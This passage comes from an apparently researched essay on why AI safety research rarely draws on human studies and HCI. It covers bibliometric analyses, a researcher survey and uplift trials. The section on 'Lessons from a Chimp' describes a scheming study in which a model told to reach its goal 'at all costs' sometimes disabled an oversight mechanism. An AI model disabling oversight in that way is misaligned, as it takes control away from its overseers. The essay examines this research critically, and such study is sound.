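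Their other measures show a weaker division. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. The figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from a few prolific authors connecting everyone in the network, whatever their field.

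### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a simpler rule to decide which papers belong to each field. They counted everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018 as ethics, which gave them 1,775 papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of safety labs and researchers, including preprints.

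A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. A passing citation scores 2, and a discussion that runs through the paper scores 3. The integration score measures how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together. Each paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether each score is high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2).

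| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

In radical confrontation, authors reject the other field's framing of the problem. For example, some ethics researchers argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that existing systems often lack. In compartmentalized coexistence, authors include both fields' concerns without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, authors work through the disagreements and look for problems the fields can solve together.

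Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether it was deliberate. A researcher writing about protecting an image classifier from tampering may have no reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The category also includes papers that mention the other field only in passing, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. Although the figure is good evidence that few researchers write about the relationship between the fields, it is weak evidence that they are avoiding it.

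Of the 32 papers that were confrontational toward the other field, 26 came from ethics and 6 from safety, so an ethics paper was more than four times as likely to be confrontational. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers were confrontational. Safety researchers refer to ethics more often than ethics researchers refer to safety, but they seldom argue with it.

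The publication data do not establish which community is more hostile. FAccT and AIES publish essays by lawyers and philosophers as well as technical work, and an essay has more room for an attack on another field than a report of a new training method does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may not capture forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers also argue.

To check the language model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures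 are not an independent check. The main result could still hold despite many errors. If the model had missed two papers in the rare modes for every one it found, 86% of all the papers would still be disengaged.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted ways of reducing risk into nine categories for ethics and eight for safety. "Human-computer interaction and factors" is one of the ethics categories and has no equivalent on the safety side. It includes research on overreliance and trust (110 papers), on keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions (76) and on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine (38). The safety categories include scalable oversight, with 29 papers. An experiment on whether people catch an AI's mistakes would therefore fit best under ethics, even if its purpose was to prevent a loss of control.

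Yet researchers do connect the fields on some subjects, including human oversight. It is a central topic in 20% of the critical bridging papers, compared with 12% of the confrontational papers and 10% of the papers in compartmentalized coexistence. The groups are small, so these differences could be due to chance. Resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, is a topic in 20% of disengaged papers and in none of the 59 bridging papers.

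### How often safety researchers study people

Silva and Oduro had one language model screen the titles and abstracts of all 69,290 papers for a focus on safety or ethics. A second model examined the 8,374 candidates, dropped those where safety or ethics was only a side issue, and recorded the methods and evidence in the rest. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers these conferences accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and by 2025 safety had overtaken its 1,213 papers. The fields use very different methods. A paper can use several methods, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

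| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

In absolute terms, about 24 safety papers in six years studied people, compared with about 440 ethics papers.

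Research specifically on catastrophic dangers is almost as rare. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 that tested models for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling models that may be working against their developers, and 1 on biological risk. These 28 papers make up 1.3% of the safety papers. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming or training models to behave as intended.

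The 1.3% understates how much work bears on catastrophe. Someone may study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive model, and Silva and Oduro count another 113 papers on scalable oversight separately. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports because it covers only ten conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. Even an accurate low count would not show that a community regards a subject as irrelevant. Few safety researchers would call biological weapons or scheming irrelevant, despite the low counts for both. The scarcity of human studies, by itself, does not show that safety researchers consider them irrelevant either.

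Silva and Oduro's definitions also exclude some human studies from safety. They limit safety to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so a study of patients hurt by bad AI advice counts as ethics. Work on the reliability and explanation of narrower systems forms a third class, which counts as neither safety nor ethics. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews would probably belong to this class, since it tested explanations from a simple text classifier.

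Silva and Oduro openly treat the definition of safety as a choice, and they show how much depends on it by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. Both collections include 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety. Silva and Oduro's screening model classed only 27.3% of these as safety, with 32.1% classed as general machine learning, 31.0% as reliability and explanation, and 9.6% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more often about ethics, at 81.1%. Their findings on "safety research" therefore mostly describe different papers.

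The definition cannot explain the whole gap, because it does not exclude human studies of highly capable systems. Jain and colleagues' experiments on how people and AI can check facts together would qualify, since they were meant to help people supervise stronger models. If such experiments were common at these conferences, Silva and Oduro would have found more than two dozen.

### How often safety tests include people

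Companies and researchers also publish evaluations, which are tests of whether a particular AI system is safe. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides them into three layers. Capability evaluations test what a system can produce, human-interaction evaluations test how it affects the people who use it, and systemic evaluations examine its effects on society. With misinformation, for example, researchers could test how often a model makes false statements, whether readers believe them, and how public trust in the news changes.

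Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most assessed capabilities, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic effects were "rare". They suggest that companies contributed to this pattern by publishing mainly capability evaluations with large new models. They count overreliance experiments as safety evaluations, and even usability, since a system that fails its users may harm them. By their definition, much of what CHI publishes about generative AI could count as safety research.

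Later reviews describe a similar gap. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) labelled more than 200 evaluations and found that most looked at the model without considering where and how people use it. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), evaluations that involve people or last more than one exchange tend to be red-teaming exercises. These assume that the user is trying to misuse the model, so they reveal little about ordinary users who trust it too much.

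*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail. Such a score can show that a model gives bad advice 3% of the time, but not whether anyone would notice. The review's definition of safety includes ethics and privacy, so the reliance on these scores is not limited to research on catastrophic risks.

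*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that evaluations usually use participants as outside judges who rate a model's answers for harmfulness or truth, rather than studying the participants' own behaviour. Silva and Oduro's coding scheme likewise separates ratings by people from participant studies, so some of the safety papers outside the 1.1% may still use human raters.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* reports that about 9% of papers at leading computer science venues are studies involving human data. This is close to Silva and Oduro's figure for ethics and about eight times their figure for safety. The difference from safety may be smaller, because "human data" could include the ratings that Silva and Oduro count separately. Still, the figures suggest that ethics researchers use human studies about as often as computer scientists in general,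 and that safety researchers use them less often.

### The missing HCI conferences

None of the three collections includes the proceedings of CHI or CSCW. A few papers from those conferences may have entered Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection through the safety labs. Otherwise, these studies include HCI research only if it appeared at FAccT, AIES or a general AI conference.

The omission is large. CHI accepted 1,702 papers in 2026 alone, nearly as many as the six-year total of 1,708 for the three ethics conferences in Silva and Oduro's collection. Most CHI papers have nothing to do with AI safety, but even a small number that did could change the results. If CHI and CSCW had published 100 human studies over those six years that met Silva and Oduro's definition of safety, adding them would raise the share of safety papers that study people from 1.1% to 5.4%.

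It also affects which HCI research the studies capture. All three treat FAccT as an ethics venue, and about a quarter of the papers it accepted in 2026 focused mainly on experiences and interactions. If researchers submit the code-checking experiment to FAccT, it counts as ethics under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method, but all three studies miss it if they submit it to CHI. It could count as safety if the researchers work at Google DeepMind, one of the labs on the list. The HCI research in these studies therefore looks more like ethics than HCI as a whole does.

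These figures also don't show whether HCI researchers connect safety and ethics or form a third group. Adding CHI papers to the data would lower Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% if many HCI researchers co-author with people in both fields. If they mostly co-author with one another, the papers would add a large cluster with few links to either field.

### Separation and exclusion

Most pairs of research fields share few authors because researchers specialise. Roytburg and Miller compare their network with randomised versions of itself, not with another pair of fields such as computer vision and robotics. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say whether 83.1% is high or normal for neighbouring fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 95.4% has the same limitation.

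The conference data also contain only accepted papers. Safety would have very few human studies of AI oversight if reviewers at machine-learning conferences rejected them all, if nobody submitted any, or if researchers preferred CHI because its reviewers know how to judge an experiment with people. Only rejection by reviewers would be exclusion. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of submissions and rejections, or surveys asking researchers why they chose their methods and venues.

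Researchers who work separately can still use each other's results. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it is a clearer sign of collaboration, and they accept that it misses other kinds of influence. A safety researcher could read Bansal and colleagues' paper and redesign an oversight experiment because of it without ever meeting an HCI researcher. Measuring how often that happens would require counting the citations between safety papers and the CHI and CSCW proceedings.

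## Differences in method, publishing and trust

Safety researchers run few studies with people. Citation counts would show whether they use HCI studies, but not why they run so few of their own. In 2026, Bo and colleagues asked researchers directly, surveying 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewing 17 of them. Among those surveyed, 32 described their main field as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (which includes HCI), 25 as governance and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethical theory).

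### How researchers value studies with people

Respondents rated how often they did various kinds of human research, such as interviews, laboratory experiments and fieldwork, and how useful it would be in their work. In every discipline, they valued it more than they practised it. Technical and governance researchers did less of it than sociotechnical researchers and valued it less. Rating a method as useful takes less effort than using it, so the gap between perceived usefulness and practice may partly reflect good intentions.

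The survey then described four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased AI advice in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. For each risk, respondents rated four ways of studying it on a five-point scale. Two involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and the other two, such as building a benchmark, did not. Bo and colleagues calculated the difference between the ratings for the two kinds of method and estimated which factors changed it.

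| | Preference for human methods, in points |
|---|---|
| Sociotechnical researcher, serious present risk | 0.74 |
| Change if the risk is low | −0.38 |
| Change if the risk lies in the future | −0.33 |
| Change if the researcher is technical | −0.32 |
| Change if the researcher works on governance | −0.24 (not significant) |

If these effects simply add up, technical researchers preferred human methods by 0.42 points for a serious present risk, but by only 0.09 for a serious future one such as extinction. They therefore thought studies of people were about as useful as the alternatives for the kind of risk that matters most to the safety community.

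But none of the options resembled the code-checking experiment. For extinction, the two methods involving people were asking expert red-teamers to test strategies against misalignment and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI. Each risk also had its own set of methods, so the drop for future risks may partly reflect which methods were offered.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people from both safety and ethics. Anyone who attends has already shown some interest in the other field. Only seven respondents worked in industry, although AI companies do much of the research on their own models. The interviewees had volunteered, and ten of the 17 had some experience of research with people. Bo and colleagues reason that sceptics stayed away, so the real difference between disciplines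 is probably larger than they found. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. The label "technical" also covers anyone who trains or evaluates models, whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

### Time, money and participants

Respondents also rated how much different obstacles had kept them from doing research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). The disciplines did not differ significantly on any of these, so sociotechnical researchers do the studies despite facing the same obstacles.

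One technical researcher told the interviewers that losing a grant had forced them to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI that used neuroscience methods. A sociotechnical researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These figures come from two people describing very different projects, though Bo and colleagues treat them as typical of the two kinds of research. Neuroscience is expensive, and the lower figure presumably leaves out salaries. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing had 199 participants. Paying 200 people $15 each would cost $3,000, much closer to the cost of the computational paper.

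Time is harder to save. The same sociotechnical researcher said a colleague who ran large studies with people wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives "a good result, and then it's done". Others described waiting for ethics approval, or recruiting several times because scammers had posed as participants. A governance researcher estimated that a field study might take ten times as long and reach fewer people.

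Safety researchers also often work at companies or non-profits that have no ethics board to approve research with people. Universities have these boards, so a policy manager at one non-profit pays for university students to run the studies.

### What counts as evidence

Researchers can use a benchmark to test dozens of models on thousands of questions, and anyone can run it again when a new model comes out. Interviews are harder to scale, and one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was also "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied, in effect, that a careful interviewer can learn a lot from ten people, and blamed the resistance to qualitative work on an obsession with scale.

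Small qualitative studies and experiments have different uses. Ten interviews can reveal a problem nobody had thought to measure, or explain a result, but they can't show how common the problem is. Kaufman and Murali used both kinds of evidence to learn things that a benchmark of the model would not have revealed. Their experiment showed how often programmers missed faulty assertions, and the think-aloud sessions helped explain why.

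Metrics can also measure the wrong thing. Another technical researcher complained that people in the field invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then agree to treat it as "the metric for goodness". Human studies have the same weakness when researchers ask participants how much they trust an AI. One interviewee doubted how researchers measure trust. The mismatch between trust and agreement in Gao and colleagues' code-review study supports that doubt.

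Safety researchers don't always hold their own work to a higher standard either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without checking how often they would occur by chance. Excitement about the ape research faded after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

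Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in studies of scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it find information showing that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. The model sometimes disabled it. Without a comparison with milder instructions, it is hard to tell whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or following a badly worded order. The critics work at the UK AI Security Institute and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their criticism covers studies up to mid-2025.

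An HCI reviewer would make many of the same demands as an AI safety reviewer, including control groups and a clear account of what would count against the hypothesis. Both communities care about rigour, but they notice different faults, and each is more forgiving of its own usual methods.

### The human studies that safety researchers accept

Several of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed preferred uplift trials to other kinds of human study. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" usually means a change in what people can do because they have access to AI. Researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable gain, but safety researchers are mostly interested in gains that create or increase a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

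*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the largest trials. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, which scientists can use to build viruses from genetic code. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet or leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. They received no training on the equipment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reviews such trials, lists a modest benefit from the AI at intermediate stages.

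Other uplift trials look more like benchmarks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions and did computer tasks from tests that developers use to score AI models, such as LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. With AI, they were about four times as accurate. A safety researcher who is used to comparing models can understand that result quickly, because the score of a person with AI can be listed in the same table as the models' scores.

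These uplift trials show that safety researchers will accept studies with human participants and small samples. The review includes one 2025 laboratory test with eight participants and another with ten, far fewer than the 1,626 in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The trials also use a design familiar from HCI, in which researchers give some people an AI tool, withhold it from others and compare the results. They appeal to safety researchers because they concern deaths on a large scale and because their results bear directly on the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks.

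The code-checking experiment could borrow that form. Researchers would measure how much an AI's explanations raise or lower the share of planted sabotage that reviewers catch, and a developer could refuse to let the AI change important code if that share fell below a set minimum. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that HCI might appeal more to safety researchers if it were "aesthetically" different in its wording and motives. A threshold would change the substance of the work, because someone would have to act on the result.

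Some uplift researchers now favour methods that HCI researchers have long defended. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, recommends "description over power", meaning that researchers should closely observe how AI changes what participants do, and combine qualitative and quantitative data, rather than recruit enough participants to prove statistically that uplift occurred. This is more helpful to a regulator who wants to know where the danger arises than to a company that has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bo and colleagues point out that uplift researchers also struggle to make their tasks realistic and seldom draw on the HCI literature about that problem.

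If human studies become fashionable in AI safety, researchers may run them badly. Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing", the superficial inclusion of participants to make a result look valid. For example, a company might ask 20 people whether a new oversight tool seems trustworthy and, when they say yes, announce that users have validated the tool, without testing whether they catch errors when using it. A rule that every safety evaluation must include people could encourage human-washing, so Bo and colleagues want researchers to learn the methods before anyone makes them compulsory.

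### Peer review, preprints and forums

HCI researchers build careers on papers in peer-reviewed conferences such as CHI. Safety researchers often post preprints or write for LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a community interested in better reasoning, or for its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that most academics regarded alignment as a fringe interest until recently, so the people who cared about it built their own places to train, publish and find funding.

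Many AI safety researchers expect human-level AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. For someone who thinks two years remain, a study that takes a year from ethics approval to publication takes half the remaining time. Such short timelines are a good reason to share results early, but a weaker reason to avoid studying people, since HCI researchers can post preprints too. Bansal and colleagues' paper, for example, was available in 2020, the year before it appeared at CHI.

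The speed of AI development is a better argument against slow experiments than against slow publishing. The biology trial, which came out in February 2026, has "Mid-2025" in its title because its results apply to the models of that time. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that some models change too often for anyone to keep testing them with people. That is a serious problem for measuring how much a particular model helps a novice, but less so for studying overreliance, which has persisted through several generations of AI.

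In 2023, David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only being too busy has much to do with urgency, and none of these reasons is a complaint about the quality of peer-reviewed research.

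Working in a small circle also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to consider applicants he already knew, because he had to vet the strangers. But people in a small circle can miss what others have done. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research "rediscover" existing methods. Funding narrows the circle further. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and the article discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder.

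Kevin Frazier, a law professor, disagrees that the community is closed. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he points to members in many countries and professions, from computer scientists to lawyers. However, he counts people who share some of the community's concerns but haven't called themselves members. A biologist in another country who worries about AI makes the group of concerned people more varied, but doesn't review an alignment researcher's experiment before it influences others.

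Peer review does not guarantee sound study design either. Reviewers had passed many of the studies of AI explanations whose design Bansal and colleagues later criticised. Forums sometimes do better because readers can see objections alongside the original post. Christiano's objections to Critch's scores for research areas, for example, appear below the scores, whereas a CHI paper has no space for comments.

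Reviewers can also reject work because they dislike its message. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a 2024 journal issue on AI and power, told Justin Hendrix that several of its papers had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had objected that papers were too negative about the AI community or generalised too much about it (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The contributors to the issue then reviewed one another's papers. This may have improved their arguments, but it is the same kind of closed circle that critics see in AI safety.

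### Distrust on both sides

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper in that issue by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community maintains itself through forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the community's forums. The people who shaped the student's moral beliefs would then also be supplying the evidence for them.

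This is a fair warning about how errors could spread, but it isn't evidence of any particular error. Most research fields, including HCI, recruit students, hold competitions and teach newcomers what to worry about. The community is also looser than the description suggests. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated money from a funder tied to effective altruism like any other grant and didn't ask about the funder's ideology. She had also met people who wore the movement's merchandise and said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

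The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much more hostile argument in the same issue. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of seven movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to the British and American eugenics tradition. They also accuse the people pursuing that goal of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres spent ten years in the community and worked on AI safety.

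Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label treats separate beliefs as one ideology. Gebru and Torres apply it both to Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI may cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

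Brennan is right that an idea's ancestry doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which HCI and safety researchers both use. But the reply does not address a better argument in the same paper. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but cannot properly test an undefined one like "AGI" for safety. Many catastrophic-risk researchers would agree, since they worry about systems too general to test in every situation. However, Gebru and Torres question whether anyone should build such a system, while most technical safety researchers assume that someone will.

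HCI researchers have sometimes been hostile too. Gilbert writes that the word "alignment" became popular among "researchers/enthusiasts/grifters" interested in artificial general intelligence and cryptocurrency. This remark comes in the second paragraph and may put safety researchers off before they reach his useful advice about 40 years of earlier work. Chen objects to the safety label for a political reason. He fears that it will reduce disputes about surveillance and workers' power to routine audits and technical checks, and better experiments would not address that concern.

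Häggström (2024), writing from the safety side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics, though he had expected them from both. This matches Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later count of confrontational papers. He complains that ethicists who dismiss existential risk seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He also cites an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics, which counts against the fear that one draws attention from the other.

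Häggström says his sympathies are with the safety side, and part of his evidence comes from conversations with safety researchers. The imbalance may also have a simpler cause than bad arguments, because people who already have funding have less reason to ask others to step aside. One of the governance researchers in Bo's study said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where they met.

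Safety researchers tend to express their distrust of HCI by questioning its rigour and its relevance to systems that deceive their overseers. A governance researcher called existing trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed", and a technical researcher thought that studying online workers or undergraduates made results less relevant.

HCI researchers have good replies to some of these objections. They can recruit professionals, as Kaufman and Murali did for most of their sample. The usual alternative, asking a language model to predict how people would react, also has validity problems. The worry about deception will remain until someone runs experiments with deceptive models, but the lack of those experiments is hardly a reason for safety researchers not to fund them.

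### Quality, habit, prestige and acquaintance

If a study isn't classed as AI safety because of its quality, the researchers can usually identify what to change. They can find better participants if the sample is unsuitable, or count missed errors if trust ratings don't predict behaviour. A reason based on habit or status would still apply to a flawless study.

In Bo's survey, technical and sociotechnical researchers were equally concerned about whether human studies are robust and useful, with both groups rating this barrier at 1.1 out of 4. Technical researchers gave higher ratings to uncertainty about how to do such studies (1.9, compared with 0.87) and to their preference for existing data (1.7, compared with 0.71). These ratings are a rough measure, but they suggest that technical researchers avoid studying people more from habit and lack of training than from a considered judgment that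 the research is weak. The committed sceptics, though, may not have answered the survey.

Worries about careers and publication scored low, averaging about 1, but could be decisive for individuals. A technical researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies because colleagues would think she was "doing 'woman' research". A student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks planned to slip questions about people into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with people in technology, describes a similar ranking within AI ethics. Work that used numbers and automation gained some legitimacy, while work that drew on people's lived experience did not.

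Prestige can also limit what HCI researchers are asked to contribute. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists human-AI interaction first among four communities that AI safety needs. In its plan, HCI researchers would find out what guarantees people want before they trust a system, and other specialists would then design, build and verify it. The plan leaves out whether people can catch the system's mistakes once it is running, a question HCI researchers are better placed to answer than the other three communities.

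The easiest obstacle to remove may be that the two kinds of researcher don't know each other. One interviewee wanted expertise in human-centred AI but had trouble finding people who had it. The division is less obvious where both kinds of researcher work in the same place. Three of the twelve people who wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, including Summerfield, also worked on Kirk and colleagues' experiment with warm and cold chatbots.
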